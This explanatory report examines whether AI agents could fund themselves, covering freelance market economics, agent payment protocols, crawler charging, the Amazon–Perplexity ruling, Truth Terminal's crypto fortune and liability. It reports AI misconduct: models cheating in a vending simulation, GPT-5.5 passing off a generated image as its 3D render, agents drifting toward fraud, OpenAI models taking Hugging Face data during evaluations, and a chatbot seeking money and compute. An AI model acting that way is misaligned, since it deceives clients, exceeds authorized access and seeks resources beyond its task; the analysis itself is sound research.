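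Payments from real customers are much harder to find. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 LinkedIn post by Benavides, who had come up with the idea for an agent and built it. The agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week, or less than ten cents a post. MiniMax says its inexpensive M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour. At that rate, a week of continuous work would cost $168, leaving $32 for every other expense. An agent like this could conceivably cover its own costs, though one week is a short trial, and websites that pay for blog posts may not buy thousands more.

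Other agents have brought in more money, but with more human help or from sources other than work. The agent that ran Anthropic's office shop relied on people to restock the shelves and handle the purchases, and the chatbot Truth Terminal got its fortune from crypto tokens.

### Why the profits would not keep compounding

If an agent did make a profit, it could spend the money on more attempts and make a larger one. An agent that starts with $10,000 must multiply its money by 100,000 to reach $1 billion. With a monthly return of r, the number of months it needs is

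n = ln(100,000) / ln(1 + r)

At 5% a month this is about 236 months, or nearly 20 years, and at 50% it is about 28 months. The formula assumes that the agent can always find more work at the same price. The earlier example, in which each $5 attempt brought back $10 on average, is therefore not enough to show that an agent could keep earning 50% a month.

Upwork is far too small for that. The data firm Vollna counted a little over 2.2 million projects posted there in 2025, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Suppose every project paid $100 and the agent attempted each one once, with 10% acceptance. It would make about 183,000 attempts a month at an average gain of $5 each, for a monthly profit of roughly $917,000. An agent growing by 50% a month would reach that limit after about 13 months, when it had $1.8 million. If it then kept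 adding $917,000 a month, it would need another 90 years to accumulate $1 billion. Finding ten times as much work would delay reaching the limit by less than six months.

Competition would probably slow it down before then. In the example, the agent spends $50 on attempts for each job it completes, so its break-even price is $50. A rival running the same model has the same costs and can offer to do the job for $90. The first agent can then offer $80, and so on until neither makes a profit. Better models don't protect the agent if everyone can rent them. If acceptance rises to 40%, the break-even price falls to $12.50, and most of the benefit goes to clients.

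Price seems to matter more in this market than it used to. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes research by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026. Demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Hourly rates became a better predictor of who got hired, while education, job history and client ratings became worse predictors. This might help a new agent with no references get its first jobs, but its customers would quickly leave for a cheaper agent. It would also compete with people who use the same tools. Huxiu reports that 76% of freelancers on Fiverr, another marketplace, already use AI.

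Pay for some AI work has started to fall. In the first quarter of 2026, Upwork had 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative production than a year earlier, but the average contract paid 13% less. Total spending on these contracts still rose by about 65%, so the market was hardly saturated. But a price cut reduces the agent's profit by a larger percentage than it reduces the price. If the $100 job pays $87 and nothing else changes, the agent's profit per attempt drops 26%, from $5 to $3.70.

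An agent that sells work online may also have to compete with its own clients, who can use AI themselves. Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing activity on contracts of $500 or less. Huxiu attributes this to clients using a chatbot for the simple translations, posters and product descriptions they once paid someone else to make. A client who knows that $5 of compute will produce an acceptable poster has little reason to pay an agent $100 for one.

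An agent could spend its profits on doing better work instead of making more attempts. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) reports on FrontierML, a set of 21 machine-learning tasks in which agents receive $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing power and data. Stronger agents reliably produced better results when they had more money. This is direct evidence that money can be useful to an agent whose task is not to make money. However, the spending would pay for itself only if clients valued the improvement at more than it cost, and rivals could buy the same improvement.

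### Whether one niche is enough

Some people think an agent will not be able to fund itself, because its costs will exceed anything it can earn without a human sponsor. Qu and colleagues accept that this is fair for the near term. On long jobs, agents build on their own earlier mistakes, so a small error at the start can ruin the result. Qu and colleagues also say that researchers lack good tests that count both revenue and costs.

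They reply that an agent only has to make money in one narrow field, or only now and then, and the number of such fields should grow as models get cheaper. An agent can arguably survive lean periods more easily than a shop can. When there is no profitable work, it can stop running and pay nothing for inference, whereas the boutique in San Francisco owes $7,500 in rent every month.

Evidence from 2026 has weakened the objection, at least on the question of ability. Qu and colleagues relied in April on the 2.5% success rate, and the best model has since achieved a rate more than 16 times as high. Agents can do much better still in a narrow field. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts. All 63 together cost $75, or $1.29 per success, which was about half the figure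 for Fable 5. These were test tasks, not paid jobs, but a programmer would charge far more than $1.29 for even a few minutes' work.

Such a low cost also means that anyone else can enter the niche. An agent could keep its profit only if something held competitors back, such as private data, loyal customers or ignorance of the opportunity. Qu and colleagues recognize that opportunities decay and expect a successful agent to keep changing its methods. But they consider such self-modification unreliable at present, because an agent that revises its own instructions may get worse at things it could already do.

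Finding a niche is not easy either. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that took professionals longer, so an agent could not just pick short ones. It would have to learn from experience which jobs it could do, and agents are poor judges of their own work. The Center's automated judge approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators approved 6.3%. An agent that used a similar check before sending work to clients would deliver roughly two failures for every success. Its ratings would fall, and a marketplace might close its account.

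Demand also appears to be moving away from the simplest jobs. According to Huxiu, entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. An agent that failed at a larger project would probably waste more compute, though larger projects are not necessarily harder for agents. Agents also still fall short of professional standards in some kinds of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

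The reply is therefore probably right that some agent could cover its running costs for a while, especially through short programming jobs. But one week of blogging income and a few shops that lost money are little evidence that an agent could do so for a year. And if niches are small and soon attract rivals, an agent that relies on them is unlikely to become rich.

### When illicit work pays more

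An agent might respond to shrinking profits by looking for other kinds of work. Qu and colleagues argue that one built to maximize long-term revenue may discover that illegal or gray-market activities pay much better than honest ones. It could gradually drift into spam or fraud without its developers intending it, by trying different methods and increasingly using those that brought in money. It might even hire people for the parts of a crime that require a physical presence.

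Their evidence is that people already use language models for spam, phishing and other kinds of deception. This shows that the models are useful for such work, but people chose those crimes, so it does not show that an agent would drift into crime on its own. The simulated vending business is closer to what they describe, because some models cheated there without being told to, although cheating was not always profitable.

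An example from the Remote Labor Index suggests how drift might begin in freelance work. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not come from the model. Evaluators could catch this by opening the 3D file, but a busy client might look only at the picture and pay. The agent had no money at stake, so it may have just been taking a shortcut. But if its training or its notes recorded which jobs clients had paid for, the fake would count as a success and the agent would have reason to repeat it.

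Competition makes the problem worse. Once rivals have driven the price of the $100 job down to $50, the agent makes no profit from honest work. Fraud is then more profitable if it brings in even slightly more than its costs, including the expected punishment. The law also keeps many competitors out of illegal markets, which helps keep profits there high. An agent that must cover its costs to keep running would have the strongest incentive to turn to illegal work just after its honest work stopped being profitable.

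Qu and colleagues think training can reduce the danger if it teaches agents to respect legal and ethical limits for their own sake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved as if it had learned such a limit when it refused, on ethical grounds, to join a cartel. But Qu and colleagues doubt that any training will hold perfectly through years of economic pressure. They assume that the developer sets the goal of earning money and that the agent never changes it. Fraud by such an agent would serve an assigned goal, so it would be weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than phishing by an agent that was only supposed to translate books.

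Drift could also happen without any single agent changing its behavior. Suppose a thousand developers each release a self-funding agent, and a few of the agents are more willing to cheat than the rest. If cheating earns more, the honest agents will more often run out of money and stop, and after a year the cheats will make up a larger share of those still running.

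## How agents pay for data and services

Income is useful to an agent only if the agent can spend it, and most online sellers expect the customer to be a person. In *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, Papper writes that an agent trying to use a new API, an interface through which one program requests data or work from another, has to get through a login page built for people, ask someone to add a payment card and generate an access key. Agents often hand these steps back to their users. The difficulty is real, although Papper works for Cloudflare, which carries the traffic of more than 20% of websites and hopes to sell a remedy.

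Cards are also too expensive for very small purchases. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites a standard US card fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents per online payment. If a data request costs one cent, the fee is 30 times the price. An agent could pay once for a month's access instead, but then it would have to predict which services it would need.

### Paying inside a web request

The most widely used payment protocol for agents is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after the web status code "402 Payment Required". According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), the 1997 version of the HTTP standard reserved that code for future use, and it then went unused for more than twenty years. Coinbase gave x402 to the Linux Foundation in April 2026, Ledger Insights reports.

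Suppose the translating agent wants an entry from a specialist dictionary that charges one cent per lookup. Following the steps in Cloudflare's *x402* documentation, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent requests the entry from the dictionary's server.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the currency it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment with the key to its crypto wallet and repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
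4. The server checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain, usually through an outside company called a facilitator.
5. The server sends the entry.

Agents usually pay in USDC, a stablecoin (a crypto token meant to stay worth one dollar). The facilitator pays the blockchain's fee. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimate that recording 136.7 million of these payments cost about $356,000, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. Their second estimate is about a tenth of a cent each. A payment of a tenth of a cent can therefore cost more to record than it is worth. To avoid this, sellers can collect a batch of payments and settle them later, according to Coinbase's *How it works*.

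The seller doesn't need to know who is buying, because the payment itself serves as the credential. As Lohe, Ridgely and Papper explain in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, this means an agent that could never pass a bank's identity check can still be a customer. They also list the absence of chargebacks as an advantage, though it is one for the seller. If a seller sends back nonsense, no card company will reverse the payment. That would matter a good deal to a model like Claude Opus 4.8, which has a record of wiring money to fraudulent wholesalers. Buyers also give up some privacy. *Hardening x402* (2026) points out that each payment gives both the seller and the facilitator a plain-text description of the purchase and the reason for it, so a drug-testing agent could reveal which compounds it was looking at.

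A person normally has to set up the wallet and put money in it. After that, x402 doesn't require anyone to approve payments, and none of its five steps limits the agent's total spending, so any limit has to come from the wallet. The simplest limit is the wallet's balance. Papper describes wallets, announced by Cloudflare in July 2026, that add other limits. A person owns the main account and gives each agent a "virtual wallet" with an allowance, a list of approved sellers and a maximum payment size. When spending reaches the limit, someone in charge of the main account can raise it.

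A maximum of $1 per payment would stop a single large fraud, but only the allowance would prevent an agent stuck in a loop from spending $864 a day by repeating a one-cent request every second. An agent with an allowance of $10 a week also has no use for extra income in its owner's account, so the obvious way for it to get more resources is to have the allowance raised.

### A signed record of what the user authorized

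An x402 payment proves that whoever holds the key agreed to pay, but not that the user wanted the purchase. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 to address this, and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. AP2 uses signed digital records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that process the payment.

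Both kinds of mandate have an open form, which sets limits before the agent has chosen anything, and a closed form, which applies to one finished purchase. If the user is present, AP2 has them review and approve the final purchase directly. Otherwise, the user approves the open mandates beforehand. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, the agent then fills a cart, the merchant signs a record of its contents, and the agent picks the open mandates that cover the purchase and completes it.

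The tree planter's owner might authorize 500 seedlings for at most $1,000, from either of two nurseries, on a particular card. If one nursery charges $950, the agent can buy the seedlings without asking. If the cheapest offer is $1,050, the purchase falls outside the mandate and the payment companies have grounds to reject it. The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include a range for the amount, a total budget for repeated payments, and the permitted merchants and cards or accounts. Because the spending limit is part of the signed record, the merchant and the bank can both see what the user agreed to if there is a dispute.

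A mandate cannot show that the agent bought sensibly. One for "café supplies under $500" could easily have covered Mona's 3,000 rubber gloves.

AP2 and x402 can work together, and AP2's designers provide a sample in which an agent pays through x402 while its user is away. Qu and colleagues mention both protocols as ways for a self-funding agent to pay its bills. But x402 seems a much better fit, because AP2 starts from a user's authorization and the agent they describe may no longer have a user.

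Many consumer agents buy through accounts that already exist. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, which opened on December 2, 2026 to subscribers paying $20 a month, can make purchases through any account the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). The card issuer, the shop or the agent's developer can set a spending limit. The shop may be unable to distinguish such a purchase from one the customer made personally.

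### Charging crawlers for web pages

AI companies have mostly collected web pages without paying, using programs called crawlers that fetch pages automatically. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify were for AI training in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. Websites used to tolerate search engines' crawlers because the search engines sent them visitors in return, but AI crawlers send very few. PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations as 50% of crawls waste* gives Cloudflare's figures for summer 2025, when Anthropic's crawler fetched 38,000 pages for every visitor it sent back and OpenAI's fetched 1,091.

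Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes a scheme for charging AI crawlers. A site's owner sets one price per request for the whole site and chooses whether each crawler gets in free, pays or is blocked. The crawler's operator registers with Cloudflare and signs every request with a key, so nobody else can charge requests to its account. The crawler can request a page, read the price in the HTTP 402 (Payment Required) reply and repeat the request, agreeing to that price, or it can state the most it will pay in its first request. If the site's price is no higher than that maximum, Cloudflare delivers the page and charges the site's price. A crawler therefore loses nothing by stating its true maximum, at least until owners start using those offers to set their prices. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the operator and pays the site.

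A crawler that does not pay gets the 402 reply and no page. In practice this blocks the crawler, but its operator can see from the reply that a deal is possible.

The scheme makes an agent pay again each time it returns to a page. Suppose a site charges half a cent a page and the translating agent wants 50,000 pages of bilingual text. The first visit costs $250, which may be a bargain. A second visit to check for changes costs another $250 even if nothing has changed, and Cloudflare found that more than half of the traffic from legitimate crawlers goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit. A page can also supply thousands of AI answers after a single crawl. In July 2026 Cloudflare therefore began testing Pay Per Use, which pays publishers when their material is used in an AI product. The AI company sets the price and reports its own usage. Cloudflare checks that each reported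 use belongs to a publisher in the program, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*, but that check would not reveal uses the company left out.

There is little evidence that crawlers pay. A year after launching pay per crawl, Cloudflare was still taking applications for a private test of it. Sites on its network send bots more than a billion 402 replies a day, but Cloudflare says these "too often go unheard", partly because sites and bots had no agreed format for them. AI companies do pay for some content. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, mostly negotiated one at a time. Such contracts probably account for far more spending on data than the purchases crawlers decide to make.

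Cloudflare has tried to put pressure on AI companies that refuse to pay for content. The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026) describes new default settings that, from September 15, 2026, block training crawlers and AI agents from pages with advertising unless the site owner allows them. The defaults apply to new sites and to free users who have never changed their settings. The Next Web doubts that one company can fix the market, since some of Google's and Apple's crawlers might get past the block.

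For services other than web pages, Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) opened to sellers in the United States on September 30. It uses x402 and allows prices from a tenth of a cent to $100. The first sellers offer web searches, stock-market signals, PDF files and the use of AI models, so an agent with a few dollars can buy data or compute without opening an account. One seller, API2PDF, had found that asking customers for a credit card after the first month cut sign-ups by more than half. Search Engine Journal notes that Cloudflare published no transaction counts or payouts for the Gateway or Pay Per Use.

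### Access without permission

A site can charge or block an agent only if it can tell that the visitor is an agent. Identifying agents was central to Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that shops for its users. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) recounts that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognize and block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* explains that Amazon also complained that it had to filter out AI traffic before charging advertisers for ad views.

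On March 9, 2026, a district court sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out while the case continued, reasoning that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if its customers had agreed. About a week later, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold (Weld, 2026, *9th Circ. Pauses Ban On Perplexity Bot's Amazon Shopping*). It threw the order out on August 4. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Ninth Circuit is the first federal appeals court to consider how the anti-hacking law applies to AI agents.

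The court's reasoning depended on how the assistant works. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that it was the user who "accessed" Amazon, with a tool's help, so Amazon would probably lose its hacking claim against Perplexity. It also thought the harm Amazon described was weak, since one complaint was that the assistant might not find customers the best price. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had joined the American Civil Liberties Union in urging the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, welcomed the result in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

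The decision is narrow. The court judged only whether Amazon was likely to win, and the case has gone back to the district court. Amazon could still argue that Perplexity broke the store's terms of service. The judges also said the result might be different for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. The translating agent would fit that description if it ran on a cloud server and chose for itself which sites to visit.

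The ruling also does not settle whether AI companies may copy pages to train their models. News publishers are suing OpenAI over that question, which is separate from whether a shopper may send an AI assistant to a store.

Comet's assistant visits Amazon because a user has asked it to shop there, but other agents have taken data that nobody asked them to get. In July 2026, OpenAI models took internal data from the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. An agent can therefore take data illicitly, as it can money, as a means to an assigned goal. However, these tests were about exploiting security flaws, so a break-in was much closer to the assigned task than it would be for an agent asked to translate text.

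### How much agents really buy

*Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted about 138.5 million x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, by the end of September 2026. FintecDaily adds that 87% of them were for ten cents or less, and that agents spent most often on AI model use, followed by data and search. *Hardening x402* repeats an estimate of $600 million a year for the whole protocol.

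Ling and colleagues checked who was paying whom and counted 136.7 million payments on Base between September 17, 2025, and June 23, 2026, worth $44.1 million in total. That is about $58 million a year, less than a tenth of the larger estimate. Looser counting may explain some of the gap, because including every transfer of the same technical form on Base would raise the total to $772 million. The Chainalysis count probably follows a different rule too, because it ends three months later but is barely higher. At the average rate for the first half of 2026, those three months would have added about 14 million payments.

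To separate purchases from other traffic, Ling and colleagues traced where the paying wallets got their money and where the recipients sent it. They grouped wallets that shared an unusual source of funds or had addresses too similar to be a coincidence, then used these groups to sort the payments.

| Who received the payment | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The payer itself, or a wallet in a closed loop that no money left | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
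| Another wallet in the payer's own group | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| A wallet with no established link to the payer | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

In November 2025, three wallets made about 27 million payments, almost entirely to themselves, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. An operator called lnpay used 337 wallets to send 31.6 million payments to its own hub, and 98% of the money went back to the wallet that had supplied it. The operation cost lnpay about $6,900.

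Operators have reasons to do this. Public rankings list services by the number of payments they complete, and the prices of some crypto tokens depend partly on the belief that x402 is busy. Facilitators were covering the blockchain fees, so an extra payment cost the operator almost nothing. When the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on January 1, 2026, traffic saw its largest lasting drop, although some operators were winding down at about the same time. Speculation drove the first surge in October 2025, after the launch of PING, a token that people could create by paying through x402.

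Some payments within a group may come from real customers. A company that manages wallets for many users' agents could fund them all from one account, which would look like lnpay's fleet on the blockchain. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range for independent trade over the 280 days, from $187,861 to $20.3 million, or about $670 to $72,000 a day. The lower total is the amount they could trace from unlinked payers to services listed in Coinbase's public catalog. The upper total includes everything they could not prove to be fictitious. Five shops like Luna's boutique would take in about $670 a day.

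Sellers have earned little. The catalog's 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10 or more. An agent trying to cover its costs by selling data this way would have found very few customers. Total spending by agents must be higher than these figures, which leave out card payments and purchases that Dots and similar agents make through a user's accounts.

Wallets that paid services in the catalog and belonged to no known operator were far busier at some hours of the day than at others, while the operators' wallets ran at almost the same rate around the clock. Ling and colleagues take the daily rhythm as a sign of human demand. If they are right, most of the agents that bought from real services did so while their users were awake and had given them a task. An agent collecting data for its own purposes would have no particular reason to follow that rhythm,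 so these look mostly like purchases made for assigned tasks.

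## Truth Terminal and who may own an AI's money

In July 2024 a chatbot called Truth Terminal asked a billionaire for money on X and got about $50,000. By October 20 its crypto wallet was worth more than $1 million on paper. Raising money does not seem to have been its assigned task, which makes the case unusually interesting for the instrumental convergence argument. The case is also confusing, because people did much of what headlines credited to the AI and because a chatbot cannot legally own anything.

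### From a chatbot to a paper fortune

In March 2024, Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, began letting two instances of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talk to each other and publishing the conversations as Infinite Backrooms. The models kept returning to an obscene internet meme from the 1990s and built a mock religion around it. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* dates the release of Truth Terminal to June 17. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) describes Truth Terminal as a version of Llama 70b, whose weights anyone can download, further trained by Ayrey on his own conversations with Claude.

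In early July the bot posted that it was discussing its purchase and release with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who offered a grant instead. According to the Daily Dot, the bot asked for a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for more training, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", and a stipend for Ayrey. Andreessen sent about 0.87 bitcoin, then worth just over $50,000, and Ayrey confirmed it had arrived, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*.

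On October 10 somebody created Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, a memecoin named after the mock religion. A memecoin is a crypto token whose price depends on the popularity of a joke, not on any business. An X user asked Truth Terminal for a wallet address, it replied with one, and people began sending it tokens. The bot promoted GOAT enthusiastically, and The Information reported that all the GOAT in existence was worth over $500 million within ten days. The 1.93 million GOAT in the bot's wallet were worth $1 million when the price first reached 52 cents.

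The gifts continued, and around the start of 2025 the wallet held more than 500 different memecoins with a quoted value of $43 million, according to CryptoRank. Ayrey had by then learned that he was legally responsible for the wallet, the bot's intellectual property and its management. *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025) reports that he set up a foundation to take over these responsibilities, with the power to hire staff and buy processors. He said the aim for 2025 was to make the bot a "sovereign, independent entity". According to CoinGape, he also recruited a council of people to act as the bot's agents and advocates. CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?* reports that he later announced the last transfer of its treasury.

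The foundation has not made the bot a legal person. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, a later Argentine column, puts the bot's earnings at $66 million and says it cannot spend any of the money. The bot's holdings have probably also lost much of their value. *What Is Fartcoin?* (Rabbit, 2026), a guide on a crypto-trading site, reports that Fartcoin, a memecoin that accounted for much of the bot's early wealth, had dropped 92% from its peak.

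### What the model did and what people did

ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* summarizes a statement in which Ayrey says that Truth Terminal wrote its own posts. Truth Terminal also wrote the list of things to spend a grant on, and The Information reports that it started promoting GOAT without prompting from Ayrey.

But Ayrey had a large say in what the public saw. Blockworks says he approved the posts, and Lazar says he filtered out racism and chose which messages the bot would answer. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey told Agnew that he picks promising branches among the model's possible outputs and continues from there. All these accounts can be true, since a model can write every word of a feed that a person edits. Editing can, however, change how often the model seems to ask for money. If one draft in 20 contains a request for money and the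 editor picks those drafts because he finds them funniest, most of the published posts could be requests for money.

Ayrey also controlled the funds. When Andreessen wanted to send the bitcoin, the model made up an address, according to MDZ, and any money sent there would have been lost. Ayrey created a real wallet and corrected the post. The bot's first purchase was $1,000 worth of access to an image generator, from Ayrey. Because the bot could act only through him, he must have been on both sides of the deal.

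Other people supplied the fortune. Nobody knows who created GOAT, though Ayrey had signaled in August that he might do something similar. Automated accounts that look for memes to promote helped spread it, traders bid up the price, and people sent the bot tokens in the hope of publicity. A skeptic quoted by the Daily Dot concluded that the AI had neither planned anything nor manipulated anyone. The skeptic seems right that it had no plan, but its posts did lead people to give it tokens. Ayrey told Agnew that the model had persuaded him, through sheer force of humor, to do things on its behalf.

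The best evidence for instrumental convergence in this case is a conversation on Infinite Backrooms in which Truth Terminal listed its goals. They included improving itself, getting more compute and launching a token to raise $5 million, along with making strange films, writing jokes and planting forests. Omohundro would expect an agent with such a mixture of projects to want money and compute first. But Ayrey had trained the model on conversations full of speculation about AI, and stories in which an AI wants servers and freedom are very common. A model that imitated them would produce much the same list without having reasoned that compute would help with its other goals. The request for "financial security" is also consistent with both explanations. Savings would protect the bot if Ayrey stopped paying to run it, but a model imitating a person in its position would ask for them too.

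### Lobstar Wilde and the price of a large holding

An agent that holds its own keys is more independent than one whose transfers go through a person, but it is also much easier to rob. Lobstar Wilde, an agent that received about $50,000 in tokens in February 2026, could send funds itself. It gave away a large holding by mistake, and no bank can reverse a blockchain transfer. Truth Terminal made a comparable error when it invented a bitcoin address, but Ayrey caught it. Many people have also tried to trick Truth Terminal into sending them money, which Lazar calls pointless as long as every transfer goes through Ayrey.

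The recipient of Lobstar Wilde's tokens reportedly sold them for about $40,000, far less than their quoted value. Journalists usually value a holding by multiplying the number of tokens by the latest price. That price comes from the last trade, which may have been worth only a few dollars, so it is a poor guide to what somebody would pay for millions of tokens at once.

Many memecoins trade against a pool, which is a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by fixed rules). The pool contains some of the tokens and some money. A common rule keeps the product of the two amounts constant, so each token sold into the pool fetches a little less than the one before. If the pool holds T tokens and D dollars, someone who sells q tokens receives, before fees,

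D × q / (T + q)

Suppose a pool holds 10 million tokens and $50,000, so the quoted price is half a cent. A holding of 40 million tokens is worth $200,000 on paper. Selling all of it brings in $50,000 × 40/50, or $40,000, and pushes the price down by 96%. The first 10 million tokens would fetch $25,000 and the other 30 million only $15,000. Unless new buyers appear, a sale of any size can't bring in more than the $50,000 in the pool.

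These figures are invented, but they show how an apparent fortune can yield about $40,000. How much a holding yields depends on its size relative to the market. In October 2024, Lazar thought Truth Terminal could probably sell its GOAT for a good part of the quoted price. That is plausible, because it owned only about 0.2% of the supply and many people were trading. But CryptoRank says that selling the tokens in its later treasury of 500 memecoins would more or less kill the projects behind them. Traders might also take a sale as a sign that the bot had withdrawn its support.

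Companies have the same problem with large holdings. The writer Molly White describes one that valued 7.3 billion tokens at $703.4 million by multiplying the number of tokens by the market price. About ten weeks later it valued the same tokens at roughly $380 million, and White thinks even this was more than a sale would bring. An agent that has to pay for its own compute could run out of money by making this mistake. If its wallet shows $200,000 but the tokens would sell for only $40,000, it could pay for $10,000 of servers a month for four months, not 20.

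### Keys, bank accounts and owners

An AI can have a crypto wallet because a wallet requires no identity. Qu and colleagues point out that whoever holds the keys controls the funds, and that the blockchain has no way to disable the wallet. An agent can generate the keys itself in a fraction of a second and then make payments through a protocol such as x402.

Before opening an account, a bank must carry out a know-your-customer (KYC) check, meant to keep out criminals and people under sanctions. An American bank needs at least an individual's name, date of birth, address and identification number. An AI can't truthfully provide most of these, and because it isn't a legal person, it can't sign the contract for the account. The big crypto exchanges do similar checks, so an AI agent that holds tokens may be unable to turn them into dollars without a person's help.

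How much this hinders an agent depends on what it wants to buy. It needs a person, or a forged identity, to rent an office or pay wages through a bank. But some companies already sell cloud computing and access to AI models for cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues give the example of OpenRouter, which provides access to many language models. An agent that wants only compute could therefore do without a bank, as Xu proposes, if somebody pays it in cryptocurrency.

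Being able to spend money is different from owning it. A thief who copies the keys to somebody's wallet can empty it, but the tokens still belong to the victim. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains that under current law an AI system is itself property, and that its owner may take whatever it earns. When an agent shops with a customer's card, the money remains the customer's until the purchase, and any fee a company's agent earns belongs to the company. Ownership of gifts is less clear. Andreessen wrote to the bot, but the bot could not legally be the recipient, and the Daily Dot could say only that the money went to the bot "or to Ayrey".

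Ayrey first planned to move the wallet into a trust or something similar. An ordinary trust needs a beneficiary who can go to court if the trustees misuse the money, and a chatbot cannot do that. A foundation avoids the problem because it is a legal person that can own assets for a stated purpose without shareholders. Under this arrangement, the foundation owns the tokens and Truth Terminal still owns nothing. The people who run the foundation decide how far to follow the bot's requests.

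A company can work as a shell for an AI in the same way. It can open accounts, sign leases and sue, while an agent makes most of the decisions, much as Luna does at Andon Labs' boutique. The agent doesn't control the company, since the shareholders can replace the agent whenever they like. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law even allows a company with no members. A founder could set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its last member.

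It is doubtful that this would work. Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for some time, often 90 days. Bayern suggests having two such companies own each other, but a court might well reject that arrangement. The company could sign contracts for the agent, but it would have trouble opening a bank account. Under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, American banks normally have to identify at least one human who controls a company before they open its first account. In practice, the agent would need a cooperative person to act as director, and that person could take the money.

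### Making an agent answer for damage

Someone also has to pay when an agent does harm. Qu and colleagues note that no legal system treats AI software as an independent actor, so courts look to its developers, deployers or operators. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability suit against the developers of a chatbot over a teenager's suicide.

This works well enough while there is a known developer with money. It works badly for an agent that someone released anonymously, that has since copied itself and changed its methods, and whose income goes to a wallet only it can open. Qu and colleagues describe how such copies might share a wallet with the developer, keep separate wallets, or keep separate wallets and pass some of the surplus back. A developer who takes a share has profited from the agent's conduct, which gives victims somebody to sue.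 Victims have the least recourse when the copies keep separate wallets and pay nothing back.

One proposal is to give the agent a limited legal personality, similar to a company's, so that a court can reach assets held by the agent. Victims could sue the agent, and a court could fine it, order it to stop, or require it to carry insurance or post a bond. This legal status need not include anything like human rights.

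The threat of losing those assets deters fraud only if they are large enough. Suppose an agent can gain $600 by defrauding a customer, and the authorities catch one fraud in four, making the agent return the $600 and pay a penalty. Fraud brings in $450 on average before penalties, so the penalty has to exceed $1,800 to make it unprofitable. If the agent owns only $200, the threat of losing it reduces the average gain by just $50, and fraud is still profitable. A bond of more than $1,800 would solve this, but it would have to be larger if the agent could cheat many customers before anyone noticed.

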